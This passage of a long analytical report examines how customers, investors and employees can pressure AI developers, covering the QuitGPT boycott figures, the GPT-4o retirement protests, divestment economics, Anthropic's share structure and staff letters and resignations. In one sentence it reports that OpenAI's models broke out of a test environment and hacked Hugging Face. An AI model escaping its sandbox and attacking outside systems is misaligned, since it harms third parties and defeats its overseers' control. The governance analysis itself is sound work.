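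On Monday, March 2, Altman conceded that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, he also announced plans to amend the contract so that OpenAI's systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens.

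### How large the boycott was

Most of the widely quoted figures came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. The table gives the Sensor Tower changes that Lee reported, with some arithmetic in the last column. Changes are from the day before unless the table says otherwise.

| US measure | Change | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Up 295% on Saturday | About four times Friday's number, which is unpublished |
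| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday to Tuesday | Up 200% on the previous 30 days' average | About three times the usual number |
| ChatGPT downloads | Up 14% on Friday, down 13% on Saturday, down 5% on Sunday | About 6% below Thursday's number by Sunday |
| Claude downloads | Up 37% on Friday, up 51% on Saturday | About twice Thursday's number by Saturday |
| ChatGPT daily users | Down 13% on Saturday, down 5% on Sunday | Down 2% on the previous week |
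| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday | From about 50 on Friday to just over 5,000 on Monday |

A percentage rise doesn't show how many people acted unless the starting number is known. The 295% rise in Americans removing ChatGPT between Friday and Saturday could have been from 10,000 to 39,500 or from 100,000 to 395,000. Only in the case of reviews did Lee give a number, for Monday, that can be used to calculate the earlier counts. Assuming the percentages all describe the same set of reviews, the 775% surge that made headlines was a rise from about 50 to about 430.

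The size of a fall also depends on which day it is compared with. Saturday's 13% fall in ChatGPT downloads followed a 14% rise on Friday, so it returned them to about Thursday's level. Daily users also fell by 13% between Friday and Saturday, but people probably use ChatGPT less at weekends anyway, and the drop from the previous week was 2%. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell more, by 17% on Sunday compared with the week before. An assessor should prefer comparisons with the same day of an earlier week, and look at several measures.

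Numbers also change as people repeat them. Lee wrote that, over the previous month, the number of uninstalls had changed by an average of 9% from one day to the next. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reported this as a typical daily uninstall rate of 9%. At that rate, ChatGPT would lose about 94% of its installations in a month. The organizers later said that uninstalls had risen by almost 600%, twice Sensor Tower's figure.

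Claude's growth doesn't show how many people left ChatGPT. Its downloads had already jumped on Friday, when Anthropic's refusal was in the news and OpenAI had barely announced its deal, so many of the new users may simply have liked what Anthropic did. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so even the 10% growth in Claude's daily users worldwide on Monday equalled only about 0.17% of ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT's daily users worldwide grew by 3% that day.

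The organizers' counts rose quickly, but it is unclear what they counted. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported a claim of 700,000 before the Pentagon contract. It rose to 1.5 million around March 2 and to 2.5 million later that week. According to FOX 13 News, the 2.5 million covered people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* reported that QuitGPT's website described the number as an estimate from signatures, share counts and app data, so it may include some people twice. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been under 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

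Cancelled subscriptions matter most for revenue, but claims about how many there were differ widely. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported 1.5 million. In the later Psst.org interview, the organizers claimed 4.5 million supporters but said they had directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org had not verified either figure. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year. Alberto considered a more drastic case in which 10 million people leave, 500,000 of them paying subscribers. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, which over a year is about 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

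### Usage and revenue afterwards

ChatGPT kept growing. OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that messages from every age group had increased in the first quarter, although two of those three months came before the Pentagon contract. By December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. In *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, Faisal (2026) described the subscriber total as roughly double February's, but added that it included business plans and the February figure did not. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives OpenAI's February figures as 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Compared with that combined 59 million, the December total was about 70% higher.

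OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. It then stayed near $50 billion a year through October and November, about 20% below the company's target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reported that the new model's poor reception was partly to blame, and described strong competition for business customers. GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November, so it can't have caused October's flat revenue. But the boycott is an even less likely cause of the slowdown, because revenue grew for two quarters between them.

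The boycott may still have hurt OpenAI, since the company might have grown faster without it, but later losses of market share do not prove that the boycott hurt it. Alberto noted that ChatGPT's share of US mobile use had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the Pentagon contract, so an assessor would have to subtract that trend before attributing any of the later losses to the boycott.

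### What moved OpenAI

Altman announced the amendment within three days of the deal, before most monthly subscriptions had come up for renewal. OpenAI could see people leaving but had lost little money, so any effect of the cancellations came mostly through fear of what might follow. Publicity and pressure from staff may also have led to the amendment. Altman's remark was about how the deal looked, and he was due to meet all employees the next day. The organizers credited employees as well as the public. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each pressure mattered, because they all arrived on the same weekend and pushed in the same direction.

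QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by large technology companies, and it wanted the company to refuse work on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract but amended it. Altman had already said over the weekend that the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, so the amendment strengthened or somewhat widened an existing promise. It offered nothing new to people outside the United States. Customers also cannot check how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network. The organizers had demanded an end to the donations since the boycott began, and they were still demanding it when they spoke to Psst.org.

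This fits the earlier finding that an organization's dependence on a group varies with what the group demands. Giving up the contract would have meant losing up to $200 million and probably some goodwill in Washington, and a loss of $48 million a year in subscriptions might not outweigh that. The company gave up very little by adding a clause, so a modest fear of losing customers or staff was enough to justify it. An assessor should therefore compare a concession with what the company had already promised before calling it a victory.

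### The users who would not leave

The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 were complaining about their own service. Lai collected English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14. Two researchers independently sorted the posts by theme and agreed closely. Fewer than half of the posts, about 41%, fitted any of their ten categories.

Some users attached to GPT-4o thought of it as a companion that could exist nowhere else. One wrote of a named character, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few posts about moving to another service and argued that these users could not leave, in practice and in their own minds, so they could only protest. In an earlier case, when a companion app shut down, users who thought of their companions as portable tried to recreate them elsewhere. Attachment therefore makes leaving harder mainly for people who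 tie the companion to one company's model. But people who had calmly moved to a rival had little reason to post under #Keep4o, so few of them would appear there however many there were.

Lai also tested what turned private grief into public demands. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, the share was 52%. Posts about friendship and grief showed no such pattern. The result supports the idea that people protest more when a company takes away a choice than when it merely disappoints them. It is tentative because 31 posts is a small sample and complaints about lost choice are close to claims about a right to choose.

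OpenAI's concession was temporary. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that the company kept GPT-4o for paying users only and said it would watch how many people used it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, and it did so despite a second wave of protest. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 900,000. The percentage also understated how many people wanted to use GPT-4o, because most users were on the free plan and couldn't choose it.

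Restoring GPT-4o gave OpenAI nearly six months to find out how many customers it might lose, so by January it could retire the model with much less doubt. The protesters did win lasting changes, as OpenAI took their feedback into account in later models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies were. Users with enough skill also had some means of exit, and a few tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o by training other systems on its answers.

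### Which conduct customers can punish

Customers are best at punishing a developer for what it does to them. The ChatGPT Pro subscribers, for example, could see at once how lower usage limits would affect them. Customers can punish a developer even more easily for a disappointing model, because if each of them buys what works best, the developer will suffer without any campaign.

Pressure from customers mostly fails to deter harm to other people. A customer can tell when a model gives worse answers but not when its developer neglects security or cuts short a safety test. Even if she finds out, the model works as well as before, and the collective action problem discourages her from leaving for the sake of others. Some of the harm people object to comes from services that other customers, such as the Pentagon, want to buy.

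A boycott can temporarily overcome some of these obstacles. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argued that boycotts work when they are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. MediaPost's commentary replied that most consumers don't understand what they are buying from AI companies and have nowhere else to go. The evidence on switching supports Bregman for engaged users, but the commentary may be right about other users. Conditions in February 2026 were also unusually favorable, since the news was widely covered and a rival of similar quality had just refused the same work. Few safety failures will offer customers such an obvious alternative. The marketing professor Scott Galloway, who ran a campaign to unsubscribe from several technology companies and later aimed it at ChatGPT, told Fortune (2026) that most economic strikes don't work.

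Customer pressure can make a developer less careful. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, false answers were the most common frustration, at 22% of responses, and content filtering came second, at 15%. Users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated its content policy as their main reason for choosing it. Some of GPT-4o's defenders objected to the safeguards in its successors, including ones meant to detect possible health concerns. Customers like these reward accuracy, which benefits everyone, but they also punish refusals, some of which protect other people. An assessor who finds that customers have power over a developer should also ask what those customers want.

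Institutions that buy AI for many people are probably a better channel for concerns about how it affects outsiders. QuitGPT's organizers said that a supporter in Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. About 4,200 people paying $20 a month would spend $1 million a year, but a single committee can decide whether to cancel the university's contract. An institution can also ask for test results or write safety conditions into a contract before it signs, when it can most easily choose a rival.

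## Investors: selling shares or voting them

A customer who cancels her subscription takes money away from the developer, but a shareholder who sells is paid by another investor, so the company's bank balance stays the same. On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, they fell back to near $83, the price at which the company had sold them, then closed at $88.91. Those trades were between investors and did not change what Anthropic had raised, as Zinner noted in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

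Selling shares hurts a company mainly by lowering its share price. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, and it reduces the wealth of managers who are paid in shares. Selling in protest therefore works only if other investors are reluctant to buy.

### How little divestment costs a company

When investors divest, meaning they sell their holdings on principle, other investors are usually happy to buy. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds that bought oil shares as socially minded investors sold them. It also cites a study in which share prices fell only a little after a large investor announced that it was divesting.

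Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They looked at the cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors require before they will hold a company's shares. When some investors refuse to hold a group of companies, the rest must hold more of them than they otherwise would, and they want a slightly higher return for doing so. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, the rise in the cost of capital is roughly

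m × s × (1 − ρ²) × w/(1 − w)

where m is the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, s is the shunned companies' share of the market, ρ is the correlation between their returns and everyone else's, and w is the fraction of all wealth that belongs to the investors who refuse. The correlation matters because investors don't mind holding more of a share that behaves much like the ones they already own.

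If m is 5%, s is 5%, ρ is 0.8 and w is 20%, the cost of capital rises by 0.0225 percentage points, so a company that had to offer investors 10% now has to offer about 10.02%. On $100 billion of capital, that is about $22 million a year. Investors with about 92% of all wealth would have to join to raise the cost by a full percentage point. AI shares may be more volatile than the market, but even if they were twice as volatile, investors with 20% of wealth would raise the cost by only 0.09 points. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that divestment has too little effect to change what companies invest in, and advised socially minded investors to buy shares and use the votes.

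### The case for voting

Broccardo and colleagues reached similar advice by asking how much each investor has to care about other people before selling or voting works. In their model a firm causes harm worth h to the public and could prevent it at a cost of d. Prevention is worthwhile for society if h is greater than d. They write λ for the weight that an investor gives to a dollar of other people's welfare, compared with a dollar of her own. If shareholders hold a binding vote, she supports prevention when

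λ × (h − d) > her share of d

Suppose a company can spend $60 million to prevent $100 million of harm, and an investor owns a millionth of the company. Prevention costs her $60 and leaves society $40 million better off. She will vote for it unless she would refuse to sacrifice $1 to give others roughly $670,000. If most investors care even slightly about others, they will vote for prevention whenever it is worth its cost.

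Selling shares requires much more public spirit than voting them. Unless the most socially minded investors are willing to bear most of the cost of prevention, nobody sells and no firm changes. Successful divestment campaigns can also push firms into prevention that costs more than the harm. Selling works better than voting only if most investors are purely selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing.

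The case for voting depends on assumptions that fit AI developers badly. Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows the size of the harm, but people disagree enormously about the harm frontier AI could do, so two equally generous shareholders may vote in opposite directions. Broccardo and colleagues also assume that shareholders spread their money widely. A founder with 1% of the company in the example would lose $600,000 if it prevented the harm, so he would support prevention only if he were willing to give up $1 for others to gain about $67. Above all, they assume a binding vote in which shareholders can outvote the managers.

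Diversified investors also have a selfish reason for caution, because an AI accident that damaged the wider economy would damage their other holdings. Broccardo and colleagues mention this argument but leave it out of their model. The same argument can weigh against caution, since these investors gain if AI raises profits everywhere.

### When a large holder sells

A sale can do more damage if the seller knows something that other investors don't. Broccardo and colleagues cite a model by Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer in which a large, well-informed shareholder puts pressure on managers by threatening to sell. The harm comes from what other investors infer about the company from the sale, so it happens even though somebody else buys the shares.

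Suppose outsiders see a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a fault that would halve its value. Its shares then trade at 95% of what they would be worth if everyone knew the company was sound. If a major partner sells its shares and this leads outsiders to raise their estimate to 40%, the price drops to 80% of that value, a fall of about 16%.

A fall in the share price would reduce the wealth of managers who own shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. A 16% fall from $83 a share would cost each of them roughly $3 billion on paper, though they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

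But this threat deters only conduct that lowers the company's value. In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, investors care only about money, so news that a developer had cut its safety testing would lower the price only if they expected the cut to lead to lost sales, lawsuits or regulation. If they expected faster growth instead, the price might rise. A large sale is also hard to interpret, because the seller may just need the cash. Google, for example, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but it also builds rival models and might want the money for them.

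### Funding before a listing

Investors in a private company can seldom sell freely, but they can refuse to put in more money, and this form of exit can put real pressure on the company. A review cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that divestment has little or no lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares, but can affect valuations and the cost of capital for other kinds of asset. A developer that will run out of cash in six months and has only one willing backer depends heavily on that backer. If ten other investors would step in, the developer can ignore the backer's objections. Anthropic was probably closer to the second case in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

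An investor can also keep some power by paying in stages. AMD, which makes AI chips, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and installation of its chips reached certain milestones. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion if certain conditions were met. At the listing, AMD paid $2.5 billion of its commitment and Google about $10 billion, and Zinner explained that Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions attached to that money. An assessor should look at how much an investor has yet to pay, because money already paid no longer gives it this power.

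Private investors may also have a formal voice. Before Anthropic's listing, holders of its preferred stock, mostly outside investors, elected one of its seven directors. If that director did not approve a staff share plan or certain other new share issues, these holders gained extra protections. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer called loops, describes these terms and says that another investors' agreement, which Anthropic had not published, probably gave the director more powers.

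Anthropic's listing reduced its need for new investors. The company had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), and Zinner reported that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale to business partners. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30. The two sums together would cover those payments about three and a half times, even without any revenue. Investors who threatened to withhold money in 2027 would therefore have little effect. The threat might matter more later, because the commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period.

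### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares, roughly 6% of the company, to the public. The buyers received Class A shares, one of five kinds.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
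| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the founders' single Class F share decides that vote. Selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' voting majority. The seven founders vote the Class F share as a majority of them chooses, so any four of them control it, as Wise pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, so the founders and the trust can together choose the whole board. The seat that preferred investors used to fill no longer exists.

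Ordinary shareholders therefore can't elect a director or block a resolution that the founders support. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders also own Class A shares, which further reduces outsiders' voting power. On the published figures, a resolution opposed by the founders but supported by every other Class A holder would get at most about 43% of the vote.

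Lichtenberg described two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so outside investors might decide the matter. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. An assessor should check whether either has happened before assuming that shareholders' votes have no effect.

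The trust is a more promising target for someone who wants Anthropic to be careful, but its power is indirect. Trustees cannot manage the company or set its strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They act mainly through the directors they choose. The company must also tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out.

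Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked more like a good-governance body than one devoted to AI safety. Its members in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Those backgrounds don't show how they would vote in a crisis. It would be better evidence if they dismissed a director over safety, or refused to reappoint one for that reason.

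Shareholders with large enough stakes may be able to sue Anthropic's trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites the company's legal advisers on this point, but argues that such suits are unlikely to make the company safer. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but would be unlikely to sue those who allowed a dangerous and profitable strategy.

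Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no general voting rights. They and other partners have power as suppliers, because their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautioned that there is no evidence of a supplier using these rights to pressure Anthropic. If Amazon exited by selling its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares with votes, giving the buyer a voice that Amazon never had.

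Lichtenberg noted that the prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Disclosure helps investors decide whether to buy, but gives them no way to reduce the risk afterwards. People who bought shares after such a warning may also find it harder to argue in court that the company misled them.

### OpenAI and Meta

When OpenAI reorganized its ownership in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Together they owned nearly three quarters of the company but could not replace its board. Investors could still refuse to finance OpenAI, and this threat is more serious than it would be at a company with spare cash because OpenAI spends so heavily.

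At Meta, which trains its own AI models, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director, while Anthropic's founders can elect only three of seven. A shareholder with a safety concern would have to persuade Zuckerberg at Meta, the directors of OpenAI's foundation, and either the trustees or at least four founders at Anthropic.

Many investors have accepted shares with weak voting rights, though they could have refused to buy them. Lichtenberg cited data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Technology companies with more than one class that had listed since 1980 had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points.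 The most sought-after companies can most easily insist on founder control, so the difference doesn't prove that such control improves performance. But the higher returns help explain why investors rarely refuse shares because of weak voting rights.

### What a shareholder proposal can achieve

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. The board may usually ignore the result, but a vote can still matter if directors fear losing their seats or want to avoid embarrassment. In 2024 a proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won about 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. Neither company had a controlling founder, and both results were high for proposals that management opposed.

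The same opinion among investors produces a much lower share of votes in favor at a company that a founder controls. If a founder with 61% of the votes opposes a proposal, it cannot get more than 39%, so a result of 20% would mean that about half of the other votes were in favor. An assessor should exclude the founder's votes when judging what the other investors think, but count all votes when judging whether they can force a change.

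Support for the same kind of proposal also changes from year to year. Broccardo and colleagues reported that 20% of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2021, up from 3% in 2016. Support has fallen sharply since. A company can satisfy a proposal that asks for a report by publishing what it already does, so a high vote followed by a report is weaker evidence of influence than a lower vote followed by a change in how the company tests or releases models.

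### Investors who want more speed

Giving investors more power over AI developers might make the developers less careful. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that the large institutions that manage other people's savings are under pressure to show short-term profits, and pass this pressure on to companies developing AI. Strine observes that these savers also suffer as consumers and taxpayers if companies harm the public. But fund managers, who may have other priorities, vote the savers' shares.

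Some economists would defend the founders' votes as a protection against takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes Hart and Zingales's argument about a bidder who offers a high price for a company because he plans to abandon its scruples. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells even if she would prefer the company to stay as it is. Directors who fear such a bid may drop the scruples first. Hart and Zingales suggest unequal voting rights as one defense. At Anthropic, such rights prevent cautious shareholders from restraining the founders and impatient ones from replacing them, so the value of the rights depends heavily on the founders' judgment.

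The chapter warns, however, that companies that weaken ordinary shareholders can still come under pressure from suppliers and employees who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Its main example is the return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, after Microsoft and the staff opposed his dismissal. Several of Anthropic's investors sell it chips or computing capacity, so they gain as both owners and suppliers when it expands. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

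Financing contracts can turn this interest into a direct incentive. AMD's remaining commitment to buy Anthropic's shares becomes available as Anthropic installs more AMD chips, which rewards faster expansion. An investor that wanted more caution could similarly release its money only after an independent evaluator had tested the next model. It would have to insist on this condition before the developer had the cash or another willing backer.

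## Employees: resigning, refusing and speaking up

Employees ought to be the group best able to discipline a developer. A developer can usually replace an investor, but few people know how to train a frontier model, and employees who leave may take their skill to a rival. They also know things that shareholders and customers can't find out, such as which safety tests a team cut short. But employees can lose a great deal by leaving or speaking up, and they don't always want their employer to be more careful.

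### What staff can lose

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that young companies pay their staff partly in shares because they have little cash. Employees normally earn these shares over several years, a process known as vesting, and forfeit any unvested shares when they leave. Suppose an engineer has $1.5 million of unvested shares. A rival developer that wants her can offer shares worth as much, but a university or a charity can't. She can therefore credibly threaten to join the rival, but may not be able to credibly threaten to leave the industry on principle. An assessor should ask where unhappy employees would go. A move to a rival hurts the developer but does little for the public, because the engineer will do similar work there.

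Waiting has also paid well. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee who kept $1 million of shares over that year had roughly $2.8 million at the end of it.

Owning shares affects which risks employees want their company to take, as well as whether they stay. Someone on a fixed salary gains little from a gamble that might bankrupt her employer, whereas a part-owner gains a lot if it succeeds. The chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. Also, an award that vests after three years can't reflect harm that appears after ten.

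Some employees stay because they expect that whoever replaced them would do the same work and worry less about it.

### The public record since 2018

The table leaves out objections that managers accepted in private, so it probably understates what staff can achieve.

| Case | What staff wanted | Who took part | Threat to leave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven, 2018 | An end to a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage | About 4,000 signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | A few carried it out; most made none | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025 |
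| OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023 | The return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a new board | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Highly credible, since Microsoft had promised them jobs | Altman returned within days and most of the directors left |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom to criticize the company after leaving | One researcher risked nearly $2 million; 13 people later signed a letter | Most had already left | OpenAI backed down over the agreements |
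| Letter on military AI, early 2026 | Limits on military use at Google and OpenAI | Hundreds | None known | OpenAI took a Pentagon contract, then amended it |
| Resignations of February 2026 | Various things; one researcher objected to advertising | At least four senior people at three companies | Carried out | No known concession |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help in building the means to slow AI down | More than 1,100 at first, later over 1,300 | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
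| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Colleagues who would demand different conditions | One resigned; two who stayed agreed with him in public | Carried out | Huge publicity and a promise of legislation from one senator |

### Maven and the board crisis

The Maven protesters made up only about 5% of Google's workforce, but agreeing to their demand would cost the company little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while Google's revenue was more than $100 billion a year. Losing even a few dozen sought-after engineers could have cost more than losing the contract, so a modest fear of resignations was enough to justify giving way.

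The concession didn't last. Google removed its promise on weapons in February 2025, and a year later it was reportedly negotiating to supply the Pentagon on terms that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Military work had become more valuable by then. The departure of many of the 2018 protesters, or a change of opinion among those who remained, may also have mattered. An assessor who counts Maven as a victory for staff should specify the year, because the answer changed between 2018 and 2026.

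The signers of the 2026 letter were trying to solve a collective action problem that the Maven protesters hadn't faced. According to the letter, which TechRadar quoted, officials were trying to make each company fear that its rival would give in, which could work only while staff didn't know what their counterparts thought. Signing together showed them that people at the other company also objected. OpenAI took the contract anyway. It later amended the contract, but customers were protesting too, so we can't credit the change to staff alone.

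OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the clearest case of employees forcing a decision. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, and nearly all the staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had assured them all of jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. Staying under the old board looked increasingly unattractive, because outside investors were pulling out of a plan to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. In the exit, voice and loyalty game, the employees' payoff from leaving (E) was high and the value of their loyalty (L) was enormous, since OpenAI would have had little left without its staff.

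*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the episode as a victory for people with a financial stake over a board that had none, but notes that this is partly speculation. Employees may also have trusted Altman, or resented the directors for explaining themselves badly. It is also hard to refuse to sign a letter that nearly all one's colleagues have signed, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than the first.

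Whatever their motives, OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. They would find it much harder to threaten a mass departure over a neglected safety test, because no company would offer to hire 700 people at full pay to develop AI more slowly. An assessor who finds that staff can overrule a board should therefore ask whether they could make the same threat to get the company to be more cautious.

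### Paying people not to speak

Resigning usually makes it easier to criticize an employer, because the employer can no longer fire the critic. OpenAI's exit agreements took away much of that freedom. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice that faced Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024. He could sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

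The agreements worked only as long as few people knew about them. Someone who signed couldn't easily warn others, and a researcher deciding whether to join OpenAI had no way of knowing why its former staff said so little. Silence from former employees is therefore poor evidence that they left satisfied. An assessor should ask to see the documents that departing employees sign, and whether the company has released people who signed earlier versions from their terms.

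In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked developers to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

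Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those four had the most recent knowledge and the most to lose, which is a common problem with evidence from insiders.

### Why a count of resignations misleads

At least four senior people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in one week of February 2026. Their reasons varied more than Tech Brew's *One exit after another* suggested when it presented the departures as part of a pattern of people responsible for safety leaving over ethical concerns. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" and of crises beyond AI, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT, and she expected the need for revenue to lead the company to break its promises about them. The xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba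 posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

Only Hitzig objected to a decision that her employer could have reversed. Sharma's letter may have affected how colleagues felt about their work, but a manager who wanted him back would have struggled to know what to offer. An assessor should sort departures by what the person asked for and set aside those where that is unknown.

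Many people also leave quietly over safety. Some who left because they thought their employer was reckless never criticized it in public, and say they mainly expected to do better research elsewhere. Counting only resignations that come with public criticism would leave these people out, but counting all departures would include many people who just wanted a change.

### A protest that the bosses signed

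*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

These are large numbers, but the signatories' employers had little reason to resist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down at once, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI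 had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter in statements published in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The letter is therefore weak evidence of what staff could force a reluctant employer to do, but better evidence that many insiders were worried, even if they disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected comments from people who signed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder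 now at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

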